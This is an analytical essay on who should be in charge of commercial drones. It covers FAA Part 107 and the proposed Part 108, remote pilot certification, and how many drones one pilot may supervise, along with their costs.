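# Human pilots or automated flight: who should be in charge of commercial drones

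## What a drone pilot does, and what software now does instead

A commercial drone is an aircraft with nobody on board that a business flies for its work. Most weigh a few pounds and have four or more small rotors. Companies use them to photograph roofs, inspect bridges and power lines, survey crops and deliver parcels. In most countries the law makes one trained person on the ground, the remote pilot, responsible for each flight. That responsibility and the ability to direct the aircraft define the role, so a remote pilot does not have to steer.

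Software has taken over a growing share of the work, and people in the industry disagree about how much to rely on trained pilots. Some want a trained pilot for every drone in the air. Others would let one trained pilot oversee many drones, or would let software fly while an ordinary employee gives it simple instructions. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, proposed a rule called Part 108 that would remove the pilot certificate requirement and joystick control from long-distance drone flights. The White House was still reviewing the final version on 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline for issuing it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

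### Falling on people and hitting aircraft

Drones endanger outsiders mainly by falling on them or by colliding with an aircraft that has people in it.

How badly a falling drone hurts someone depends mostly on its weight and speed. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), its first general rule for commercial drones, covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds and compares them with typical private aeroplanes, which weigh between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at takeoff. Even a light drone can injure someone, though. Since 2021 the FAA has let some drones fly over people, and for most of those above 0.55 pounds it limits the injury an impact may cause. The limit is the injury that a rigid object would cause by delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, or 25 if the pilot accepts tighter restrictions on where to fly. One foot-pound is the energy of a one-pound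 weight that has dropped one foot. A two-pound drone that falls 25 feet therefore carries up to 50 foot-pounds, although a frame that crumples or glances off transfers only part of that.

Pilots can do less than one might expect to protect bystanders from a falling drone. In 2016 some companies cited the remote pilot's training as a safeguard, but the FAA replied that it was concerned about mechanical failures, only some of which a preflight check catches. The agency does not inspect the design of most small drones and expected them to fail more often than certified aircraft, so it chose to keep people out from under them.

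Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid collisions by looking out of the window and steering clear of each other, a principle called see and avoid. A drone pilot on the ground does not share the drone's view, so the FAA's answer was visual line of sight (VLOS), meaning flight in which the pilot or an observer can see the drone with unaided eyes. When the drone is too far away or too well hidden for anyone on the ground team to see, it is flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and something else has to watch for other aircraft. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, published in August 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS argued that regulators should treat the risk of collisions in the air separately from the risk to people below, because the number of people on the ground is a poor guide to the number of aircraft overhead. That seems right, since a drone falling on an empty field puts nobody at risk, but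 the same field may lie in the path of a crop-spraying plane.

Either accident becomes more likely when a drone loses its radio or mobile connection to its controller, known as a lost link. Crewed aircraft don't have this problem because their pilots are on board.

### One roof inspection

Suppose a surveyor has to photograph storm damage on the roof of a suburban house, two miles from an airport with a control tower. In the United States, the flight falls under Part 107, the 2016 rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds. eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the government's online edition of the current regulation, is detailed enough to show what the surveyor has to do throughout the day.

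The work starts with airspace and weather. Because of the control tower, the surveyor needs permission from air traffic control before taking off. Visibility must be at least three miles, and the drone must stay at least 500 feet below any cloud and generally no higher than 400 feet above the ground. At the house, the surveyor works out where the people and wires are, tests the radio link, checks the battery and briefs anyone who is helping. Software helps with much of this. The FAA's guidance to pilots, *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (Small UAS)* (2021), lists a phone app and websites for weather briefings and temporary flight restrictions. Many drones also have a geofence, a software boundary that either stops the aircraft or triggers a warning.

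Regulators have been wary of relying on geofences. When pilots' groups asked the FAA in 2016 to make them compulsory, it refused because no technical standard existed and it knew of no database that held every current restriction. It also said that pilots who have permission to enter an area, or who are dealing with an emergency, need a way to override the boundary. A technical standard and a complete database would answer the first two objections but not the third. The surveyor near the airport, for example, is allowed to fly where a geofence might stop the drone. The surveyor still decides whether to fly at all, and whether to ask the neighbours to stay indoors for ten minutes.

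Software has taken over steering more completely than any of the pilot's other jobs. The surveyor can mark out the house on a tablet, and the software plans and flies a path over the roof, corrects for gusts and triggers the camera. One person who wrote to the FAA before the 2016 rule argued that this can be safer than flying by hand, since a computer makes hundreds of corrections a second. A surveyor may still take manual control for a close look under a gutter, but for most of the flight, flying by hand is a matter of convenience.

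Watching for aircraft and people is harder to hand over to software. Under Part 107, the surveyor or an observer beside the surveyor must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, well enough to know its position and heading and to scan the sky around it. The drone's camera view does not count. If a medical helicopter appears, the drone has to give way. Software can help if the helicopter carries ADS-B, a radio broadcast of its position, because a receiver can pick up the signal long before a person hears the rotors. To avoid aircraft that do not broadcast, a drone needs full detect and avoid, with sensors that find the other aircraft and software that steers clear of it.

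In 2016 the FAA saw too little evidence that such equipment could replace a human lookout. Larger drones were already moving towards automatic equipment. At a workshop that the National Academies recorded in *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Marcie Langelier of the US Navy explained that its Triton surveillance drone was to carry automatic collision avoidance on board because aircraft close on each other too fast, and signals to the ground take too long, for the manoeuvre to wait for a person. The matter is still disputed for small commercial drones. According to CSIS, some manufacturers told the FAA that detecting aircraft that do not broadcast is an unrealistic technical burden. Private pilots' organisations answer that many old aeroplanes cannot easily carry the broadcasting equipment. The FAA's own outlook has changed a great deal, and its strategy for the next four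 years, *Drone Normalization* (2026), declares it time to move on from "looking out of plexiglass windows for collision avoidance".

A camera with the right software can spot a person in the garden. But under Part 107, the surveyor may fly over an assistant who is taking part in the operation, and may not fly most drones over a neighbour who has come out to watch. Software mostly leaves it to the surveyor to tell them apart, which is easy for someone who has met them both.

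Software handles the common failures. If the radio link to the pilot drops, a typical drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its starting point and lands. Before the 2016 rule, one commenter told the FAA that the DJI Phantom 2, then the most widely available consumer model, did this out of the box. Cameron Devries of Textron Systems Australia, which makes the larger Aerosonde drone, told Marchbank in *The unseen hand*, a feature for the magazine Flight Safety Australia, that the company automates routine checklist items and has the software start the emergency procedure before the operator has finished reading the alarm. If an engine fails, for instance, the software cuts the electrical load and turns the drone for home. Monitoring software can also detect signs of some faults minutes or hours in advance.

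When something odd happens, a remote pilot often knows less than the software does. Alan Hobbs, who studies human factors at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may have no idea the aircraft is in hail or turbulence, and cannot smell smoke. The pilot has the advantage in situations that no designer foresaw. Bill Kaliardos of the FAA told the 2018 National Academies workshop that getting an aircraft from one point to another is not hard when nothing goes wrong, but that full automation was unlikely in the foreseeable future because nobody had enough experience of the unexpected. He was thinking of large aircraft in shared airspace, so his remarks are weak evidence about a small drone over a roof in 2026.

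Problems can arise when a pilot and software share control. In August 2021 the ground workstation of a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, froze during a flight. The aircraft had a program for returning to base on its own, but the pilot did not cut the frozen link. The drone arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Marchbank recounts that investigators concluded it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had taken the unintuitive step of cutting the link.

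Finally, the surveyor is legally responsible for the flight, and software takes over none of that responsibility. Under Part 107, the remote pilot has final authority over the flight and may break any provision of the rule to the extent an in-flight emergency requires. The pilot must report a serious injury, or damage above $500 to someone else's property, to the FAA within ten days. A police officer may ask to see the pilot's certificate.

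### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers classify these arrangements by the human's role in decisions. With a human in the loop, a person makes the control decisions. With a human on the loop, software makes them while a person watches and can overrule it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part during the flight. Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer who is also chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, told Marchbank that civilian drone flying was still mostly in the loop and "one or 2 steps into the journey" towards the other two.

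His estimate is fair for whole operations, but the labels fit individual jobs better than flights. Over the roof, the surveyor is on the loop for steering and in the loop for spotting the helicopter. If the link drops, the surveyor is out of the loop until it comes back.

In automated flight, software flies and a person can intervene. In autonomous flight, software flies and no person needs to, or can, intervene. Many people use the terms interchangeably. The FAA announced in 2016 that it would permit "autonomous" flights, but then required the pilot to keep the ability to redirect them, which makes them automated in the sense given here. The standards body ASTM International has a different definition of autonomy, which *Autonomous Operations Basics* reproduces. It depends on whether a system can work out a new course of action for itself when it has no plan to follow. A drone that follows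 a fixed route with its radio switched off would not be autonomous under this definition, because it decides nothing, even though nobody could stop it.

### What the certificate certifies

Before Part 107 took effect in August 2016, American businesses flew drones under case-by-case exemptions, and their pilots needed a certificate for crewed aircraft. The most basic certificate typically required at least 20 hours of flying, a private certificate 40 and a commercial one 250. The FAA came to regard this as the wrong training, because much of it had no bearing on drones and none of it covered losing the radio link or avoiding other aircraft while flying from the ground.

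The remote pilot certificate took its place. Applicants must be at least 16, be able to read, speak, write and understand English (with allowance for medical conditions), and pass a security check and a knowledge test on subjects such as airspace, weather, emergency procedures and maintenance. Holders refresh that knowledge every two years. In 2016, the FAA estimated the out-of-pocket cost at $150. People who keep a crewed pilot's certificate current can take a training course instead of the test.

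Remote pilots do not have to pass a flight test to be certified, so a certified pilot may never have flown a drone. The syllabus in *Task C. Emergency Procedures*, a textbook chapter from Middle Tennessee State University, lists lost links, runaway drones and the loss of satellite positioning as things to know about, but the entry under "Skills" is "Not Applicable".

The labour federation AFL-CIO and an association of aerospace manufacturers objected at the time, saying that applicants should have to show they could fly. An association of flight instructors warned that people would memorise the answers and then forget them. The FAA replied that small drones are light and stay within a confined area, and that a remote pilot can end the flight at almost any moment, if necessary by sacrificing the aircraft, which the pilot of a crewed aeroplane cannot do.

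This is a good argument for the roof inspection. It is weaker for a drone ten miles away, where the pilot cannot see what lies beneath it. The FAA partly conceded this when it said it might ask for proof of flying skill before waiving the visual-line-of-sight requirement. The argument also creates a problem for people who defend the certificate today. The certificate has never tested flying skill, so abolishing it would remove only a check on knowledge.

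The FAA can waive many of the rules in Part 107. An operator who convinces the agency that a flight will be safe can get permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), over people, or with several drones per pilot. The FAA does not grant BVLOS waivers for carrying other people's goods for pay, so parcel companies have had to become certified air carriers. The FAA counted seven such carriers flying drones in its 2026 strategy. Operators cannot ask for a waiver of the requirement to have a remote pilot in command or the requirement that this pilot be certified.

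### Four requirements in one phrase

People who want the law to "require a pilot" usually picture a surveyor, one trained person flying one drone by hand. That combines four requirements (a human operator, training, one drone per person and manual control), and a regulator could adopt any of them without the others.

1. A person assigned to the flight. Under Part 107 every flight has a remote pilot in command, who carries the responsibility and must be able to direct the drone.
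2. A certificate for that person. Part 107 makes this compulsory for the pilot in command, though someone without a certificate may steer under the pilot's direct supervision.
3. A limit on drones per person, or supervision ratio, written 1:N, where N is the number of drones for which one person is responsible at the same time. Part 107 sets it at 1:1, for observers as well as pilots, unless the FAA grants a waiver.
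4. Controls for flying by hand. Part 107 contains no general requirement of this kind, which surprises many people. The FAA explained in 2016 that the pilot may direct the drone by manual control or by commands such as climb, land now or return home. Only when an uncertified person is steering must the pilot be able to take direct control at once.

A certified pilot could watch twenty drones from a desk without a joystick. A company could also put an untrained employee in charge of a single drone with manual controls. That is probably the worst arrangement, yet it satisfies three of the four conditions.

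The competing positions differ over which of these requirements to keep. Those who want to keep a trained pilot defend the first three and often hand controls too. Those who want one pilot to oversee a fleet would keep the person and the certificate but relax the supervision ratio. The Part 108 proposal would keep people responsible for flights but drop the certificate and exclude hand-flying. Evidence about one requirement may not apply to another. For example, a study of how quickly people react to an alarm is relevant to the supervision ratio and hand controls, but provides almost no evidence on whether a written test on weather and airspace improves safety.

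## The case for requiring a trained pilot

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union of more than 80,000 airline pilots, argued in 2015 that anyone flying a drone for pay should hold a commercial pilot certificate, which typically takes 250 hours in crewed aircraft. The United States had no general drone rule at the time. When the FAA decided to require only a knowledge test, ALPA (2016) asked for a flight test as well.

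The Part 108 proposal, by contrast, would have companies staff long-distance flights with flight coordinators, who watch the flights, and an operations supervisor, who is accountable for the whole operation. Neither would need an FAA certificate, and the employer would be responsible for training both.

Groups that want trained pilots in charge filed their objections in the autumn of 2025, but their demands differed. The unions asked for the most. The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, which speaks for 39 unions including ALPA, argued in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight"* (2025) that remote pilots should have training and certification equivalent to those of commercial pilots in crewed aircraft. The Pilot Institute, a school that prepares people for the FAA's drone exam, would build on the existing remote pilot certificate. Private pilots and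 crop-spraying pilots asked for less. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, in AOPA (2025), spent nearly all of its own comments on which aircraft must give way. In a joint statement, it and nine other groups asked the FAA either to license companies' drone staff or to set one training standard for every company.

### Situations nobody planned for

A trained pilot may be able to handle failures that the software's designers did not foresee. The pilots' union ALPA makes this argument most fully about airliners. Its 2024 paper against reducing airline crews, *A Gamble with Safety*, credits the safety of air travel largely to trained pilots "ready to respond to any situation".

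One argument for requiring a trained pilot comes from crop spraying. Federal pesticide rules require whoever is spraying to stop at once if anybody comes within 100 feet of the aircraft. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) point out that a survey before takeoff is not enough, because people and vehicles can enter a field at any time. The association, which represents crop-spraying businesses and their pilots, doubts that a drone or its flight coordinator would notice someone in tall corn or on hilly ground. The concern is valid, but a certificate would not address it, because a certified pilot several miles away would need a camera or sensor to see into the corn as much as an untrained employee would.

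An accident in Arizona makes a better case for having a person involved. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, flew into the same crane boom in Tolleson within minutes of each other. Debris fell into two parking lots but injured nobody. AOPA declined to guess at the cause but thought that two crashes into one obstacle suggested a systemic problem. Anyone on duty who learned of the first crash in time could have held the second drone back with a single command, without a joystick or a pilot certificate.

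The main reply is that a pilot on the ground is a poor substitute for one on board. Luuk van Dijk makes this argument about passenger aircraft in Helicopter Investor's *Drop the pilot or 'keep skin in the game?'*. He runs Daedalean, which develops autonomous flight software, so he has a product to sell. He argues that a remote pilot who loses the link is "flying blind", so the aircraft needs enough autonomy to manage alone. If that autonomy is good enough, he says, the aircraft can also finish the trip without a pilot. He would also hesitate to board an aircraft whose pilot was on the ground and had nothing to lose.

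Van Dijk's point about the link is right, and it limits how far ALPA can rely on the record of airline crews. The next step in Van Dijk's argument is weaker, because software that reliably brings a small drone home after a lost link may still be unable to continue a delivery when something unexpected is in the way.

Unforeseen events are a good reason to keep somebody on duty who knows what is happening and can stop a flight, but little reason to make that person pass a written test, since a test can't cover events that nobody foresaw. Practice might help more, and the unions ask for it. The FAA proposed five hours of experience for flight coordinators. The Transportation Trades Department compares this with the minimum of 25 hours that new airline and charter pilots must fly on paying flights with a check pilot. It also opposes the FAA's plan to count training flights towards the five hours,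 because training never fully reproduces real work. That objection seems sound, although the department offers no evidence that 25 hours is the right number for someone watching a drone.

### Hand-flying as a last resort

Some defenders also want the person on duty to be able to fly the drone. The Part 108 proposal would limit that person to simple commands, under a design rule called simplified user interaction. One of the Pilot Institute's objections is that nobody could take manual control if satellite positioning failed, according to a summary of its comment by DroneXL, a drone news site.

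Satellite positioning usually keeps a small drone in place. Without it, the drone can generally stay level, but unless it has cameras or other sensors to fall back on, its software cannot measure how far the wind is carrying it. A pilot who can see the drone can correct the drift by hand and land the drone somewhere empty.

DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025) describes a proposal by the Pilot Institute and five allied groups for a separate regulatory route for pilots who fly by hand or on simple programmed paths. Every flight would need a certified remote pilot, who could fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA granted a waiver. Before flying a model beyond visual line of sight, the pilot would need ten hours of experience flying it within view, twice the hours the FAA proposed for flight coordinators. Pilots would need either an observer or detect-and-avoid equipment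 to fly a drone between half a mile and two miles away, but neither at shorter distances. The coalition would leave the FAA's route for automated flights largely in place.

These distances are short, which favours the case for a trained pilot. A practised pilot with a joystick may well save a drone that has lost its position fix half a mile away over open ground. At ten miles, the pilot steers by camera images sent over a radio or mobile link, perhaps the same link that is failing, and may have only seconds to act.

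The certificate involves no flight test, so it fits the last-resort argument poorly. The coalition's ten hours partly address this, but its new rating would depend on a written exam of 40 to 60 questions, and pilots would renew it every two years through a free online course. Nobody would check whether they could still fly by hand. People who mostly watch software fly get little practice, so they could lose the skill before they needed it. ALPA's old demand for a flight test fits the argument far better. *Safe Small Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Operating Rules*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, also fits it far better because it calls for recency requirements, which are rules about how recently a pilot must have flown.

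The agricultural association cites a drone light show in Orlando in December 2024 as an example of too much automation. Drones collided and fell, some towards the audience, and one seriously injured a child. According to the association's account of the preliminary accident report, the remote pilot in command judged that pausing the show would be too difficult and that letting it run was safest. The association fears that long-distance flights will also make it impractical for pilots to step in. That is a fair reading, but the show did have a pilot in charge, whose presence did not help. A joystick would not have helped either, because it steers one drone at a time, but a workable way to stop the whole show might have.

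A regulator could also ask for a better fallback that works without a pilot, such as a second means of navigation or an automatic landing in a safe place. Whether this is cheaper or more reliable than a practised pilot depends on the aircraft and where it flies. The coalition is right that many small businesses already own drones that depend on the pilot.

Not everyone who wants manual controls also wants to require a pilot certificate. *Part 108*, a set of recommendations from Drone U, another drone training school, would keep a manual override for emergencies but have the FAA authorise companies instead of certifying each pilot.

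### Knowing who else is in the sky

Knowledge of the airspace is the strongest reason to require a certificate, because the current test covers it. The Transportation Trades Department argues that ground staff keep many of a pilot's duties, including avoiding other aircraft and dealing with air traffic control, so they need a pilot's knowledge.

Few people outside crop spraying seem to know how low its pilots fly. Flight logs show an average height of 38 feet during spraying passes and turns, and the agricultural association estimates that the industry flies about 24 million miles a year this low over cropland alone. A University of North Dakota study found that these pilots regularly pass within 25 feet of power lines. Yet in 2022 the committee that advised the FAA on long-distance drone flights, which the association says it was never invited to join, wrote that crewed aircraft typically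 do not operate near obstacles.

The Pilot Institute's own coalition made a similar mistake when it argued that drones and crop-spraying planes have almost no chance of meeting, since no farmer would hire both for the same job in the same field. The agricultural association has reports of the two meeting over neighbouring fields. Pilots reported five such conflicts to NASA's aviation safety reporting system for 2024, and one pilot hit the ground with a wingtip while dodging a drone. In the association's survey for that year, 16% of responding operators said they or one of their pilots had had an unsafe encounter with a drone. If a school that teaches airspace to drone pilots can overlook this risk, an employer with no aviation background probably will too.

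But those encounters happened under rules that already require a remote pilot. In one report, the plane's pilot thought the person flying the drone had lost sight of it. Knowing the rules may be necessary, but the test does not make people follow them or watch the sky.

NBAA (2025), a business aviation association of more than 11,000 companies, many of which fly their own aircraft, asked for managers with some relevant aviation experience but did not ask for pilot certificates. It considered the proposed training reasonable for people with aviation tasks but excessive for those who load parcels, who do not need to know about airspace classes.

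This shifts attention from the person watching the screen to the person who chooses the routes and writes the procedures, which makes sense when software does the flying. The agricultural association similarly called the FAA's reasons for moving from individual certificates to company responsibility "logical", but warned that much would then depend on the operations supervisor. The FAA would issue permits for simpler operations and operating certificates for more complex ones, and expected most companies to hold permits. Permit holders would have to train their staff but would not have to send the FAA their training programme. The association asked how anyone would then know whether the training met the rule, and wanted the FAA to approve it in advance, which would provide an outside check on knowledge without requiring a pilot's licence.

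In 1999 the association also started a yearly four-hour course for crop-spraying pilots, with at least half of it on aviation safety. Compared with the years before, the accident rate per 100,000 flying hours was 21.6% lower from 1999 to 2010 and 30.8% lower from 2011 to 2019. These figures are consistent with the course reducing accidents, but they don't prove that it did, as the association believes, because aircraft and equipment also changed over those two decades. They support training more than licensing, since the pilots were already licensed and the course was the industry's own.

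### The dispatcher comparison

The Pilot Institute's best argument for requiring a certificate is a comparison with airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress from the ground. The FAA certifies dispatchers, and the institute says they need 200 hours of training at an approved facility. A flight coordinator would do comparable work with five hours of experience, no standard test and whatever training the employer provided. The institute warned that some companies would provide very little.

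The comparison with dispatchers describes the job better than the unions' comparison with commercial pilots. Dispatchers and flight coordinators both watch from a desk without touching the controls. But the stakes are much lower for drones. A dispatcher may be responsible for an airliner with hundreds of people in it, while most drones that fall hurt nobody. The difference is smaller for the largest drones in the proposal, which could weigh up to 1,320 pounds.

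The institute wants flight coordinators to hold the Part 107 certificate with an added rating for automated flights beyond visual line of sight, which they would earn through a written FAA exam based on a published standard. It does not ask for 200 hours. The comparison with dispatchers therefore supports having someone other than the employer test these workers, but it does not settle how much they should have to learn.

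Critics of licensing worry that it keeps people out of a trade without making the trade safer. How serious this problem is depends on the licence. The present certificate is cheap and has more than 420,000 holders, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, so it is unlikely to be keeping many people out. The commercial certificate that ALPA wanted in 2015 would have excluded most of them. A 200-hour course would fall between the two, and would burden a two-person survey firm much more than Amazon.

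This objection doesn't apply to the Pilot Institute's written rating, which would be cheap. But a cheap written test is also the kind least likely to change how people behave during a flight. Its defenders have to show that it would catch dangerous gaps in knowledge that company training would miss, and their best example is the overlooked crop-spraying planes.

Supporters of the FAA's plan reply that companies already make long-distance flights under FAA waivers. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called many of the safety worries overstated for this reason. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks such flights are new, but it doesn't support dropping the certificate, because the companies used certified pilots to build whatever safety record they have under Part 107 waivers.

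### What the organisations stand to gain

ALPA says that economic considerations are the main motive for reducing airline crews. ALPA has an economic interest too, because its members' jobs depend on regulators continuing to believe that trained pilots are hard to replace. The international federation, IFALPA, even considered admitting remote pilots as members in *Remote Pilots*. It also opposes letting one pilot fly several drones without advance written permission from the regulator, a rule that would keep more pilots employed.

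The Pilot Institute sells courses for the Part 107 exam, and a new rating would bring it new students. DroneXL's article on the coalition's proposal ends with an advertisement for those courses. The coalition does want the renewal training to be free, though.

Crop-spraying pilots want low airspace to stay usable for them. The National Agricultural Aviation Association told its members in *Grassroots Alert* (2025) that the proposal had brought an "existential crisis", mainly because of the changes to right of way. Some drone operators also compete with crop-spraying pilots for work, although the association itself represents more than 1,000 such operators and says drones complement planes. AOPA argued that the FAA should put first the parts of the industry that pay into the federal aviation trust fund, which drone companies do not.

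The companies that want to drop the certificate have as much at stake. Each certified pilot costs them wages and training, and a delivery business that needs one pilot per drone may never make money. AOPA and the agricultural association complain that drone companies dominated the 2022 committee whose advice the FAA drew on. AOPA, which had a seat, says the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone side.

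An argument isn't wrong because it serves the interests of the person making it, but arguments made against apparent self-interest deserve more attention. Drone U sells training, yet it prefers company authorisation to pilot certificates. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and says that vague new titles such as flight coordinator lack the rigour of aviation's established certificates. Its motives may be mixed, since a company that already employs certified pilots has less to lose from the requirement than a newcomer. But it would still be paying for a safeguard that the FAA has offered to drop.

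## The case for one trained pilot overseeing many drones

A delivery company can keep its certified pilots and still cut its wage bill if the law lets each pilot oversee more than one drone. Many supporters of this middle position run drone fleets or sell equipment to those who do.

When Flytrex still had one person for each of its delivery drones, its chief executive, Yariv Bash, told the Wall Street Journal columnist Mims (2019) that he expected one person to manage a dozen eventually. But he thought that for at least ten years a human would have to pay attention throughout every flight, because of a "long tail of really weird situations" that nobody can prepare for. Seven years later, a Flytrex pilot in Texas oversees up to ten drones at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review.

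### The supervisor's desk

Pilots at Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, work in an office without a joystick or live camera feed, according to Blanks in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. Software plans and flies each route, checks the drone's condition and deals with faults. The pilots watch the flights, the weather and other air traffic, and they answer alerts. A pilot in one office may handle flights in Virginia or Texas. If a drone needs physical help, such as being straightened on its charging pad, Wing sends a ground worker based in that service area.

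Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, recreated the pilot's desk for a simulator study that Oregon State University ran with Wing. One monitor showed Wing's display of its active drones and a weather report. The other showed nearby crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, next to a message channel. When the report turned to high winds or low cloud, the researchers expected the pilot to pause the whole operation. (They found no significant rise in workload as the number of drones grew.)

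PwC Consulting's *多数機同時運航 海外調査レポート* (2025), a Japanese survey of how other countries handle drone fleets, reports that Wing told the FAA its pilots start and end automated flying, read airspace notices, look out for hazards the drones cannot detect and respond to instructions from air traffic control. If a drone strays from its route, Wing's traffic software warns the pilot. If the drone crosses its geofence, it automatically carries out a preset emergency action. When a drone has to land early, the pilot receives an alert with its coordinates and a street map.

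When PwC Consulting looked at Zipline's older fixed-wing drone at the end of 2023, Zipline's pilots could send commands such as return to base, hold, resume the mission or descend by parachute to one drone or to every drone under their control. Each drone used eight microphones to detect nearby aircraft. Amazon discloses much less about its pilots' work, and a representative told PwC Consulting that this was to protect intellectual property.

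Unlike the surveyor inspecting the roof, these pilots don't steer, and they do little of the looking. They still judge the weather and airspace before takeoff, but for a whole city at a time. The Flytrex pilot's example of a useful intervention was a similar judgement about weather. The wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and he brought it back. This is only one anecdote, and a wind sensor with a sensible threshold might have triggered the same return.

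### What regulators have approved

Part 107 limits each person to one drone at a time, so overseeing more in the United States requires a waiver or, for parcel airlines, an exemption. PwC Consulting found that six parcel companies held such exemptions by February 2025. Besides the remote pilot certificate, their pilots must hold a separate FAA authorisation and complete FAA-approved training, including training with the largest number of drones they will oversee. This partly answers the complaint that the certificate requires no practice.

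Most approved ratios of drones to pilots are small. In May 2022 Australia's regulator let Swoop Aero, a Melbourne drone logistics company, assign five drones to each pilot beyond visual line of sight, and the company told Australian Aviation that it would scale up to 30. Amazon was flying four drones per pilot by February 2025. In late 2024 Manna, an Irish delivery company, was flying three drones per pilot without observers in Ireland, but one per pilot with observers in Texas. Manna says its system can handle 20 drones per pilot, but in Ireland it must pass a test each time it wants to raise the number.

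Police forces and utilities have followed. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content from a drone maker, reports that Las Vegas police received approval for four drones per pilot in September 2025 and the New York Power Authority in January 2026. The FAA then created a faster process for public safety agencies and approved twelve more. According to DroneXL (2026), the FAA's main question was whether one pilot could supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Skydio's announcement did not include the conditions of each waiver.

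Two FAA waivers for Wing show how much those conditions matter. The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) let one pilot operate up to 50 drones from May to August 2025. Only participants could enter the area, and the drones had to stay below 200 feet unless Wing filed a notice to other airspace users. Each drone needed a geofence and a separate system to end its flight safely if the main controls failed, and a fault in one drone could not endanger the others. The *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2024), valid until the end of 2028, allows only five drones per pilot. It also covers a closed area, but the drones may fly at up to 150 miles per hour. They may fly only in daylight, with observers watching the sky and the pilot on site.

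So the same company can have a ratio of 50 drones per pilot for one kind of flying and five for another. We can learn almost nothing from the larger figure about whether one person could safely watch 50 drones over a suburb.

The committee that advised the FAA on long-distance flights in 2022 treated the number of drones per pilot as the main measure of complexity. According to PwC Consulting, it wanted companies flying small drones to obtain an operating certificate once they exceeded five drones per pilot, or 20 with more advanced automation. It took those numbers from earlier FAA approvals and safety documents, so they reflect what regulators had already accepted. The committee also wanted the person in charge to hold a remote pilot certificate with extra training in long-distance and multi-drone flight. The FAA's proposal dropped that certificate, and according to the *BVLOS Fact Sheet*,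 the agency would decide requests to fly several drones case by case.

### What a pilot costs per flight

If a pilot costs the company $40 an hour and each drone makes four flights an hour, the pilot's cost per flight is $10 divided by the number of drones the pilot oversees. Both figures are illustrative, but four flights an hour is plausible for short trips. In the sample order in Wing's *Meet the drones taking delivery to new heights*, the drone reaches the customer nine minutes after setting off to collect the package.

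| Drones per pilot | Pilot cost per flight | Where the ratio appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | Part 107 without a waiver |
| 3 | $3.33 | Manna in Ireland |
| 4 | $2.50 | Amazon; Las Vegas police |
| 5 | $2.00 | Swoop Aero in Australia |
| 10 | $1.00 | Flytrex, at its pilot's busiest |
| 20 | $0.50 | The 2022 committee's upper threshold |
| 50 | $0.20 | Wing, in a closed area |
| 100 | $0.10 | Simulation only |

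Raising the number of drones per pilot from one to four saves $7.50 a flight. Going from 20 to 100 saves 40 cents, and removing the pilot after that saves 10 cents.

Large fleets are possible only with the early savings. Zipline wanted permission for up to 130,000 flights a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026). If each flight lasted 15 minutes and the flights were spread evenly over twelve hours, about 2,700 drones would be in the air at any moment. With one pilot per drone, the company would need about 2,700 pilots on duty. With one pilot for every 20 drones it would need about 135, and with one for every 100, about 27.

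Doing without those 27 supervisors would save $13,000 a day, or nearly $5 million a year, but that is only ten cents a parcel. To justify their wages through safety alone, they would have to prevent $100,000 of harm in every million flights, which Zipline would complete in about eight days at its maximum rate. A company that relied on supervisors to prevent that much harm so often would have a serious safety problem. The stronger reason for keeping them is that somebody has to read the airspace notices and take calls from air traffic control anyway.

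The table makes large ratios look cheaper than they are, because companies also pay their pilots during quiet hours. A pilot who is allowed to watch 20 drones but has five in the air on average costs $2 a flight. Companies therefore like to run several cities from one office, and a high permitted ratio is worth little to a business without enough orders to use it.

Fleet owners would also gain little from abolishing the pilot certificate, because it is cheap to obtain and they would still have to pay the flight coordinator who replaced the pilot.

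### The owner of one drone

A roofer or farmer with only one drone has no fleet over which to spread the cost, so the ratio stays at one pilot per drone whatever the law permits.

Farmers with several drones have already benefited from this arrangement. The FAA (2024) granted a request from Hylio, a Texas company, to let one pilot fly three of its spraying drones at once, each weighing more than 55 pounds, at night and without an observer. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024), the FAA soon began giving the same permission to applicants who had not asked for it. A pilot paid $40 an hour costs about $13 per drone-hour when flying three drones. But the FAA still requires the pilot to stay within sight of the drones.

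For a roofer, the certificate costs little and the pilot is already at the house, so letting one pilot oversee more drones would change nothing. The people with the most to gain are those who want a single drone to work while they do something else, such as a farmer who wants it to check distant fences every morning.

A possible remedy is a shared remote pilot, who would supervise drones for many customers from a control centre. The farmer would put the drone on its pad, the software would fly it, and a certified pilot in another state would watch it along with nine others. If all ten drones were flying at once, a 15-minute flight would cost $1 in pilot time.

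Pilots do not have to be near the drones they oversee. In 2023 the FAA considered a request from UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, which planned to move its pilots from the launch sites to a centre in Kentucky and have them run flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. However, those pilots would all work for one airline, on routes it had planned itself.

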